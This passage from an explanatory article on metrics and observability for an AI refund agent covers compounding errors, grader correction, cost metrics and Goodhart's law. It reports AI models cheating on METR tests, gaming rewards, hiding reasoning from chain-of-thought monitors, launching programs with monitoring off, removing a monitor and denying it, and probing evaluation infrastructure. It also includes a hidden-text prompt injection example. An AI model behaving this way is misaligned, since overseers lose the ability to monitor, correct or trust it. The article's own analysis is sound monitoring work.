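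The same assumptions give a formula for how long a task can be. An agent with step accuracy p reaches an overall success rate s at a length of

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy, success falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the length to about 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the lesson that a small gain in step accuracy can allow much longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) starts from a constant rate of failure over time, and notes that doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. All three treat the constant rate as a simplification or a baseline.

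Agents can do much better than the baseline. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on chains of linked requests to software services. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9% of the links when it attempted them separately, which predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-link chains. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a chain doesn't have to pass every check that its links had to pass separately. The paper's other explanation is real competence at longer tasks. The reported results don't show how much each contributed.

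Errors also seem to become more frequent during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that mean accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of the decline is probably due to earlier mistakes, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. The later steps may also have been harder.

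The shop should therefore measure the success of runs directly. It also needs to define a successful step carefully, since all 20 tool calls in run 7902 technically succeeded.

### When the mix of tasks changes

An agent can improve at every kind of task while its overall success rate falls. This could happen if the shop introduces a new prompt just as a sale ends and customers start returning items.

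| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refund cases resolved | 2,400 of 3,000 (80%) | 4,920 of 6,000 (82%) |
| Other cases resolved | 6,720 of 7,000 (96%) | 3,880 of 4,000 (97%) |
| All cases resolved | 9,120 of 10,000 (91.2%) | 8,800 of 10,000 (88.0%) |

This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The overall rate fell because refund cases, which are harder, went from 30% of the total to 60%. To compare the prompts fairly, the shop can apply the new success rates to the old mix:

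0.3 × 82% + 0.7 × 97% = 92.5%

On that basis, the new prompt is 1.3 percentage points better. The shop can still use the overall 88.0% to decide how many employees it needs that week.

Mixing tasks can also inflate a metric. Researchers often judge a method for predicting failures by how often it ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in one pooled dataset, almost all such pairs came from different tasks, so a method could score well just by recognising hard tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions were close to chance.

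The shop should classify cases by what the customer asked for, not by what the agent did. If "refund case" means a run in which the agent requested a refund, runs in which it wrongly turned the customer away are not counted as refund cases. The success rate for refund cases could then rise because the agent wrongly turned more customers away.

### Runs that have not finished

A snapshot of an agent system includes runs that are still going. Statisticians call the durations of these runs censored, because only a minimum is known for each. An analyst who leaves these runs out is most likely to miss the long ones.

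Suppose the shop looks at ten runs that began at different times. Six have finished, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 minutes. Four are still going, after 3, 3, 5 and 8 minutes. The finished runs have a median of two minutes and a mean of 2.7. Treating the other four as if they had just finished would raise the median to three minutes, which is still too low.

Survival analysis was developed in medicine to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Its best-known tool, the Kaplan–Meier curve, uses each run for as long as somebody has observed it. If nₜ runs have lasted at least t minutes and dₜ of them finish at t, the share still going after t is

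S(t) = S(before t) × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

| Minutes | Runs that have lasted this long | Runs that finish now | Estimated share still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 45% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 22.5% |

The estimated share falls below half at four minutes, so the median is twice that of the finished runs alone. The area under the curve up to eight minutes is the average time runs take within that limit, 4.35 minutes. Both figures are rough because there are only ten runs.

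*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to steps instead of minutes. An agent could end an episode by making a "claim" at any of 20 steps, and the paper treats episodes without a claim as censored at step 20. The curves show whether agents tend to end episodes early or late, which can't be seen from the share of episodes that ended in a claim.

The method assumes that runs whose end the analyst doesn't observe would have continued like the others. This is reasonable for runs that are unfinished only because they started late. It fails if staff stop any run that looks stuck, because those runs would have taken much longer, so the curve will be too optimistic. A fixed ten-minute limit causes no bias before ten minutes, but it provides no evidence about what happens after that.

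Unfinished runs also affect success rates. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) stopped runs after 50 minutes or a fixed number of rounds and counted them as system failures. A model grader scored only the completed runs. This is fine as long as readers see both the system failure rate and the success rate among completed runs. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and gets 72 right, while another completes 60 and gets 54 right. The second has a higher success rate among completed runs (90% versus 80%) but a lower one across all tasks (54% versus 72%).

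### Correcting for a model grader's errors

Some metrics count judgements instead of facts. Suppose a model grader flags 4% of the shop's runs for telling a customer that a return has arrived when nobody has confirmed it. The true rate depends on the grader's sensitivity (another word for recall) and its specificity, the share of good runs it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct and incorrect flags:

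observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% flags 4% of runs, the true rate is (0.04 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 runs, about 130 would be real cases, and the grader would flag 104 of them. It would also flag about 296 of the 9,870 good runs, for a total of 400. The uncorrected 4% is therefore about three times too high.

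Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders and show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For the shop's grader, the threshold is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.20), or 13%, so the uncorrected rate will overstate how often rarer faults occur.

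The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), is small. At J = 0, the grader flags good and bad runs equally often, and the formula divides by zero. At J = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows with 1/J².

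The shop's J of 0.77 is high, but its estimate of the true rate is still sensitive to small errors in the specificity, because the observed 4% is so close to the 3% that false flags alone would produce. If the specificity were 96%, the true rate would be zero, and if it were 98%, the rate would be 2.6%. If staff measured the grader on 1,000 good runs and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' formula for a 95% confidence interval would put the true rate between zero and about 2.7%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the shop should use its labelling time on more good runs. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot sample to work out the best split between good and bad runs.

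*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how small the labelled samples can be in practice. It used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using 164 labelled ones. The model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-flag rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. This uncertainty matters little if a large share of pairs are similar, but it would be larger than the rate of a rare fault. The paper's confidence intervals include this uncertainty, but the method assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of pair.

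The assumption is especially risky when comparing two versions of an agent. Suppose a new prompt makes the shop's agent write more vaguely, which lowers the grader's specificity from 97% to 95%. If the true rate of false claims stays at 1.3%, the grader will flag about 6% of runs. The old correction would turn this into 3.9%, three times the true rate. Fiedler found such an error in real data on biology questions. The graders had a J of 0.09 to 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.38 to 0.53 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models ranked the wrong one higher, with high confidence. The shop should therefore label a new sample for each version it wants to compare.

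No realistic sample is large enough to measure very rare faults with this grader. One unauthorised refund in 10,000 runs would raise the share of runs it flags from 3.000% to 3.008%, so the shop needs an exact rule to detect such faults.

### Composite scores and cost per successful task

A composite score combines several metrics into one number, which makes versions easy to rank. Suppose version A of the agent resolves 90% of cases and makes one bad refund a day, while version B resolves 94% and makes ten. The shop weights the share of cases resolved and the share of runs without a bad refund equally. Version A scores about 95 and version B about 97.

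The equal weights are misleading. Nine extra bad refunds lower the score by less than 0.05 points, because even ten are a tiny share of 10,000 runs, while the extra resolved cases raise it by two. The trade-off is clearer in money. If a bad refund costs £600, version B loses another £5,400 a day and resolves 400 more cases, so it is better only if each extra resolved case is worth more than £13.50 to the shop. People can debate that figure more easily than a score of 97. For faults that the shop would not accept at any price, a separate limit is better than a weight.

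Cost per successful task is a composite with a clearer meaning. It is the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If a model costs 20p a run and succeeds 90% of the time, each success costs about 22p. A model that costs 10p a run and succeeds 60% of the time costs about 17p per success, but it leaves four times as many customers for staff to help. If helping each of them costs £3, the average cost of resolving a case is 50p with the first model and £1.30 with the second.

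An average can also hide how many tokens the last few successes took. Based on the token counts Toruk reported for two models, the more accurate one used about 5,700 tokens per correct answer and the other about 3,200. But the more accurate model solved only about 80 more tasks and used roughly 57,000 extra tokens for each, which may or may not be worthwhile depending on the tasks.

Cost metrics should count the tokens that the provider bills for. When a provider reports both tokens used and billable tokens, OpenTelemetry requires programs to report the billable number. The CNCF team also recommends an alert when one session costs several times the agent's recent average, because a jump in cost is often the first sign that an agent is stuck in a loop.

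### How the treatment of cheating moved METR's result

A single definition sometimes matters more than the rest of the calculation. METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

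In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported the result under three rules.

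| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks without cheating. This may understate its ability, since it could perhaps have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. If cheating counts as success, the metric is how often the model gets a passing result by any means, which is weak evidence of its skill at the intended work.

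Discarding the attempts has the same problem as leaving out unfinished runs. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. The usual rule seems the most sensible for a headline figure, provided the share of cheating attempts is reported next to it. But the rule depends on METR detecting the cheating, since any attempt it missed would have counted as a success.

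The shop has to make a similar choice when its agent closes a case by persuading a customer to drop a valid claim. Before comparing two versions of the agent, the shop should decide whether to count such cases as resolved, failed or excluded.

### Live metrics and outcomes that arrive later

The shop can update some metrics within seconds because the events they need come from the run itself. These include tool errors, tokens, refused requests, the number of open runs and the share of refunds without a matching return record. Live durations can look too short just after a new version goes live, because only the quick runs have finished. The age of the oldest open run is a useful addition because it rises immediately when a run gets stuck.

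Other metrics need an outcome that arrives days or weeks later, such as the warehouse's report on the missing tablet. The shop should count that loss on the day of the run, so each day's total grows as reports come in. If it used the day of the report, a fault in the old prompt could appear on the chart as a fault in the new one.

The latest days on such a chart will look too good because some complaints have not arrived yet. If 60% of complaints usually arrive within a week, a day with 12 complaints after one week should end up with about 20. The shop can show the estimate of 20, marked as provisional, or leave out days that are too recent. It should also show how many outcomes are still unknown. If 2,900 of 3,000 refunds were correct, 10 were wrong and 90 are unresolved, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.3%.

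### A metric set for the refund agent

Eight metrics would cover most of what the shop needs to know. The shop should assign each one to the day the run started and split it by prompt version and what the customer asked for.

| Metric | Formula | Source events | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure rate, for each tool | Requests with an error or no result after 60 seconds ÷ all requests | Tool request, tool result | Within about a minute |
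| Unmatched refunds | Refunds with no earlier result in the run that confirms the return of the same order ÷ all refunds | Tool result, external side effect | Within seconds |
| Refund block rate | Refused refund requests ÷ all refund requests | Tool request, permission decision | Within seconds |
| Unfinished runs | Runs with no outcome after 10 minutes ÷ runs started | Run start, outcome | After 10 minutes |
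| False claims about returns | (Share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) | Model call (with its text), tool result, staff labels | The next day |
| Cases resolved | Runs that closed the case, with no further contact about it for 7 days ÷ runs started | Run start, outcome | After 7 days |
| Cost per resolved case | (Model charges + staff time) ÷ cases resolved | Model call, human approval, outcome, staff time records | After 7 days |
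| Loss rate | Value of refunds for goods that never came back ÷ value of all refunds | External side effect, outcome | After about 30 days |

For rare faults, the shop should look at the count as well as the rate. One unmatched refund among 3,000 is 0.03%, which would be hard to notice on a chart, but a count of 1 is a reason to open the run. The shop should count refunds by the payment service's identifiers, so that a repeated record isn't counted twice. If it samples its runs, it should compute these metrics before discarding any.

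Run 7902 would have raised the number of unmatched refunds by one at 15:20:50, as soon as the payment service reported the refund. It would have added £600 to the losses 23 days later. The counts of tool failures, blocked refunds and unfinished runs would not have changed. If the customer did not mention the £600, the run would have counted as a case resolved, at a slightly lower cost than average.

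## What events and metrics cannot show

Suppose the shop records and keeps every event on its list and calculates all eight metrics correctly. An engineer could then say which calls the agent made, in what order and at what cost, but she still might not know whether the agent did the right thing, why it acted as it did, or what else happened as a result.

### Technical success and correctness

A status field shows whether a system carried out a request, but not whether anyone should have made it. In the IBM position paper *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) point out that a success code of 200 from a web service is not evidence of a correct result. In one of their examples, an agent reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard, a symbol that matches many records at once. The tool works correctly, so the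 log shows a success.

To judge whether an action was correct, someone has to compare it with a standard outside the log, such as what the user wanted or what the policy requires. That standard is often missing. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, found that live systems often lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and that nobody can reliably infer users' intentions from usage data. The refund agent's refunds are easier to check because the warehouse eventually reports what came back. But if the agent tells a customer that a lamp is safe in a bathroom, the shop may never learn whether the advice was right.

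A system can also fail while every part works. Suppose a customer returns an empty box. The warehouse scanner reads the label and records that the parcel for order 1042 has arrived, the confirmed return meets the refund rule, and the payment service issues the refund. The number of unmatched refunds stays at zero. The refund is wrong because the system assumes that the parcel contains the goods, and no part of it checks.

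Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes a study that used safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to look for failures of this kind at AI companies. It also warns that such failures can develop slowly when agents write both the code and its tests. The agents' consistent blind spots gradually get into the tests, so a 100% pass rate may only mean that the tests contain the same mistake as the code.

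It is also unclear how much of an agent's behaviour to judge at once. Steinder and Franke call the unit of observation for agents "undefined". A single model call is too small, since the refund request in run 7902 looks valid until someone compares it with the return record from call 4. The whole run is more informative but takes a lot of work to examine, and it still doesn't show whether the agent often makes this mistake or made it once by bad luck. To find out, the shop would have to run the same case many times, because a real customer's request gives it only one run.

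### Failures that appear many steps later

Steinder and Franke use the term "temporal displacement" for a failure that appears long after its cause. In their example, an agent reads an outdated memory at step 3 and fails at step 18. This illustration doesn't show how common such failures are, but one could plausibly happen at the shop.

Suppose the agent saved a note in March that customers have 60 days to return goods, and the shop cut the limit to 30 days on 1 September. In October, the agent reads the note at step 3 and, at step 18, approves a refund for goods returned after 45 days. The memory read succeeds, and the refund follows logically from the note. An engineer who looks back ten steps from the refund reaches only step 8 and finds nothing wrong. A monitor that reads only the latest ten events also misses the memory read at step 3.

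She could also misread the metrics. The wrong refunds would begin in September, so the shop might blame a prompt it changed that month when the cause was a note from March.

Steinder and Franke note that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture how fresh a memory is. They propose tracing every output back through the memories behind it and including how fresh each one is. If each note had a date, the shop could search for runs that relied on returns rules from before September. But age is only a rough guide to whether a note is true. The agent's note in run 7902 was already wrong when the agent wrote it, two seconds after the correct return record arrived.

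### Chain of thought as evidence of reasons

A model generates its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts, in the same way as its answer. This text may not include everything that influenced the model's decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect the behaviour it is looking for. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence for one property does not establish the other. A monitor may be unable to judge a faithful chain of thought because it is too technical, but may still find a plan to cheat in an incomplete one.

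The main reason to rely on chain of thought is that models often state their intentions openly in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring it alongside other safeguards, but warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not stay useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says it could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

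Reasoning text helps most when the actions are ambiguous. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test may act just like one that lacks the ability. Reasoning text can also reveal what a model was considering when it broke a rule. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tasks, and OpenAI reports that, in a group of runs likely to lead to violations, the model's reasoning considered the limits of the task every time, but the model still often went beyond them. A log of actions would have shown the violations, but not that the model had thought about the limits first.

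Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, wrote in 2026 that in his personal view people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, partly by reading their chains of thought. He added that today's systems may be "easy-mode" compared with later ones.

A model's written reasoning can omit information that influenced its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it uses one and never otherwise. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the odds that it used the hint fall by only a quarter.

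An omission does not always make the text unfaithful. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can influence a model's written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. These results are a fair objection to calling the explanations false, but they do little to help a monitor detect whether the model used the hint.

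Another objection is that the models may not have needed to reason at all on such questions, so the text was an afterthought. On harder tasks, where they cannot reach the answer without writing, the important factors might have to appear. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on open-weight models. They used questions where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a chain of thought. They then compared how often it was right with and without a particular fact in the prompt. If these shares are p₁ and p₀, the fact must have influenced at least

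R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%.

On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need its chain of thought for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer separately. They expect chain of thought to become monitorable when the behaviour requires many consecutive steps of reasoning. If so, the refund agent's reasoning would be more likely to show the shop an elaborate fraud than a slight bias towards polite customers.

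A monitor can also have the right text and misjudge it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models 59 analyses of possible security flaws, along with the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The jury gave the right label in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. With 59 cases, the gap could be due to chance, but the jury was clearly unreliable. Across three sets of analyses, it identified only four of the 34 incorrect ones.

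Reasoning text can make a monitor worse. In one UK AISI simulation, according to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result. A plausible reason may have made the action look acceptable. That would support Anthropic's decision not to show the agent's prose to the classifier for Claude Code. The effect probably varies with the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the value of reasoning text depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the prompt.

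### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes from tests in which Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did. Depending on the test, the second model judges whether a hint or another change influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took, or whether the result has a property such as cheating.

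*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it detects by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
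| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap largely closed in several tests when Astra's chains of thought were as long as its predecessor's, but not in a test with health questions. There, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical justification.

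The improvement for actions is partly misleading. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them in a more conspicuous place. OpenAI notes that Astra had no less intent to hide them.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated poor control as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning may also be unable to hide it. By September, the newest model, Astra, had much more control. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking hardly ever (1.7%). In one case, Astra was told not to think about the question, so it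 described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly.

Astra can also do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems in this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

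These figures measure what a model can do and don't show how it tends to behave. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that monitors given a model's reasoning still did much better than those given only its actions.

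The trend is nevertheless worrying. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models and some architectural changes to a greater ability to reason without writing the reasoning out, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. For now, it makes sense to treat a stated intention to cheat as strong evidence that the agent is dishonest, but the absence of one as only weak evidence that it is honest.

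### Effects outside the recorded channels

A log can record every tool call an agent makes and still miss some of their effects. Suppose the refund agent can add notes to an order, and an old accounting program refunds any order whose notes contain "refund approved". The agent writes this phrase to summarise a conversation, and the program pays the customer that night. The log correctly shows that the agent edited a note and requested no refund, but it omits the payment because the engineers who designed it did not know that a note could trigger one.

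The message board that OpenAI's agents made from a package server was a channel of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes another, in which agents launched new programs with monitoring turned off. OpenAI could still watch the agents, but not the programs they had launched. In a UK AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure. AISI noticed because the attempt set off a security alert on its own systems. If the code had affected only other people's computers, there might have been no alert.

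An agent's own account is not a reliable source for what events and metrics miss. Help Net Security reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor while moving some software and denied it when the user asked.

Some unplanned effects leave a discrepancy that staff can find later. They can compare the shop's bank statement with its refund events and see that the payment from the accounting program has no matching request. This works because a payment changes the balance. If an agent copies a customer's address into a web search, the shop still has the address, so its accounts would show no discrepancy.

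### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An agent's metric can become a target when managers reward a team for it, when engineers keep whichever prompt scores best, or when training rewards the model for a high score.

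A metric that was always a poor proxy is a different problem. Suppose the shop phones a random sample of customers each month to ask whether the agent solved their problem. It then tells its engineers to raise the share of cases in which the customer doesn't contact the shop again within seven days.

| | Before the target | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 99% | 99% |
| Cases closed with no further contact for 7 days | 91% | 96% |
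| Problems solved, according to customers | 89% | 84% |

The share of cases closed overstated success by ten points even before anyone tried to raise it, because the agent can close a case without solving the problem. The seven-day metric was only two points too high at first, but 12 points too high after three months. One of the winning prompts may have led the agent to ask customers to wait ten days before writing again. The shop should replace the first metric. It can still use the second, but not as a target, and only alongside a check whose result nobody is trying to improve.

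Passing a task is a reasonable proxy for skill as long as models rarely cheat. In METR's 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its estimated time horizon was at least 24 times longer when cheating counted as success instead of failure. METR did not show that training caused the cheating, but OpenAI found a rise in cheating in its own training runs, which makes this plausible. Cheating may also be more common than measured. AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some.

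Chain of thought can lose its value in the same way. In a second part of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, researchers used a deliberately bad proxy, rewarding models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Exame reports that the models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. Nobody had asked for false explanations, but a monitor that relied on them would have recorded the wrong reason for the choice.

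Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text is riskier still, because a model could learn to leave out a bad intention and act on it anyway. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

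A signal may weaken even when nobody targets it. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. Keeping a metric out of the reward is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that the metric will stay reliable.

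### Two refund runs with the same events

Sometimes the records fit two explanations equally well. Suppose the shop's policy says that "refunds for faulty goods need not wait for an inspection". The author meant that the goods must arrive but nobody has to examine them first. In two runs, customers write about faulty £45 kettles. The shop's recorded events for the two runs differ only in times and identifiers.

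| Step | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Email received from the customer; text not stored |
| 2 | Return record opened; status "in transit" |
| 3 | Refund policy opened; version 12 |
| 4 | Refund of £45 requested |
| 5 | Request allowed; rule "order exists, amount within price paid" |
| 6 | £45 paid |
| 7 | Case closed |

In the first run, the email is an ordinary request. The agent misreads the policy and concludes that it doesn't have to wait for the kettle to arrive. In the second, the email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat goods in transit as returned. The agent reads the policy correctly but follows the hidden instruction. Such an instruction is a prompt injection, a malicious instruction in material that an agent reads while it works.

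The shop needs to know which happened, because rewording the policy would not stop a refund caused by a malicious instruction. If both causes are equally likely to produce these events, the records don't change the odds. The engineer can still use what she knows about how common each cause is. Suppose the agent misreads the policy in one run in 10,000, and one email in 1,000 contains a malicious instruction. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. At that rate, an injection would succeed in about two runs in a million, so a misreading would be about 48 times as likely. But an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, and the odds could then change within a day.

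The text of the email would distinguish the two runs, but a hash of it would not, because two different harmless emails would also have different hashes. The agent's reasoning might help if it mentioned the instruction, but an agent can follow an instruction and cite only the policy.

In some cases even the full text would not be enough. Suppose a third email contains the hidden instruction, and the agent also tends to misread the policy. An engineer restarts the run 200 times with the instruction and 200 times without it. The agent pays the refund in 180 of the runs with the instruction and 60 of the runs without it. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues use, the instruction influenced at least (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or two-thirds, of the 180 refunds. But the engineer cannot tell whether it influenced the original refund. Bürger and colleagues say the same of their own experiments, which support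 claims about many responses but cannot show what influenced a particular one.

More records of what the agent read and wrote would not settle this, because both causes were present and either could have been enough. The engineer could also store the model's internal activations, which in principle contain more evidence. But Bürger and colleagues think that identifying the key influences in them would take significant advances in interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. They also say it is unclear which influences should count as "key".

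Other facts never enter the shop's systems. The customer may have written the hidden text himself, or he may have copied a complaint template from a website without knowing that it contained hidden text. The agent would receive the same email and do the same things in both cases, so the shop would have to investigate the customer and the website to find out which happened.

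## Deciding what to instrument

The shop could not tell the two kettle refunds apart because it had not stored the customers' emails. It could start storing every email, but the same reasoning would justify storing everything the agent reads and writes, much of which is private. Engineers can't decide alone what is worth recording, because managers often know better which mistakes would hurt customers or the business. The shop therefore needs a method that someone who doesn't write code can follow.

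### From decisions to questions, events and metrics

Many agent frameworks emit some records automatically, and a team can just keep those. A team that starts from OpenTelemetry's default fields will probably chart speed and error rates, and run 7902 would look normal on all of those charts.

*The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, argues against choosing metrics from the bottom up. Software has many measurable characteristics, and without a goal it isn't clear which to choose or how to interpret them. The method, which was first used to evaluate defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, works down from goals to questions and then to metrics. *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*, from Queen Mary University of London, similarly says that many software metrics programmes failed because their objectives were poor or non-existent.

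In this method, a goal has a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. In Basili and colleagues' example, a project manager (the viewpoint) wants to improve (the purpose) the timeliness (the issue) of the way a team processes change requests (the object). One question is how fast the team processes requests now, which the manager can answer using the average time and the share of late cases. Another is whether anyone follows the documented process. The manager can use their own rating to help answer that, since the method allows subjective metrics.

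For an agent, it helps to start with the decision that the answer will affect, and to add a step for events, because nobody can compute a metric from events that the system doesn't emit. A reviewer could take the shop's design through four steps:

1. Decision: the finance manager has to decide whether the agent may keep issuing refunds without human approval. The harm she wants to prevent is paying for goods that never come back.
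2. Question: how often does the agent refund an order when nobody has confirmed its return?
3. Events: the result of opening the return record, and the payment service's record of the refund, each with the order number in a separate field.
4. Metric: the number of unmatched refunds a week. The manager decides in advance that more than ten would end the agent's permission.

At the third step, the reviewer can ask an engineer to show the two order numbers in yesterday's records. If the engineer can't, the team can't calculate the metric yet, even if the design document includes it.

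The viewpoint matters because two people can need different values of the same metric. If a customer returns an empty box and gets a refund, the finance manager counts a loss and the support manager may count a resolved case. Basili and colleagues recommend making such differences explicit before collecting data. But their method can't ensure that people choose the right goals, and nobody will write questions about a harm they haven't thought of.

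### A hazard table for the refund agent

To look for harms more systematically, the shop can list what could go wrong and work out how early anyone could notice.

| Hazard | Earliest observable sign | Event that carries it | Time left to act | Type of check | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for goods that have not come back | The agent's note names an order with no confirmed return | Memory write, or else the tool request | 34 seconds from the note in run 7902; one second from the request | Blocking check on the request | The harness refuses; the refunds supervisor reviews refusals daily |
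| One refund paid twice after a timeout | A second request for the same intended refund | Tool request, with an identifier for the refund | About a second | Blocking check | The payment service refuses; a payments engineer investigates |
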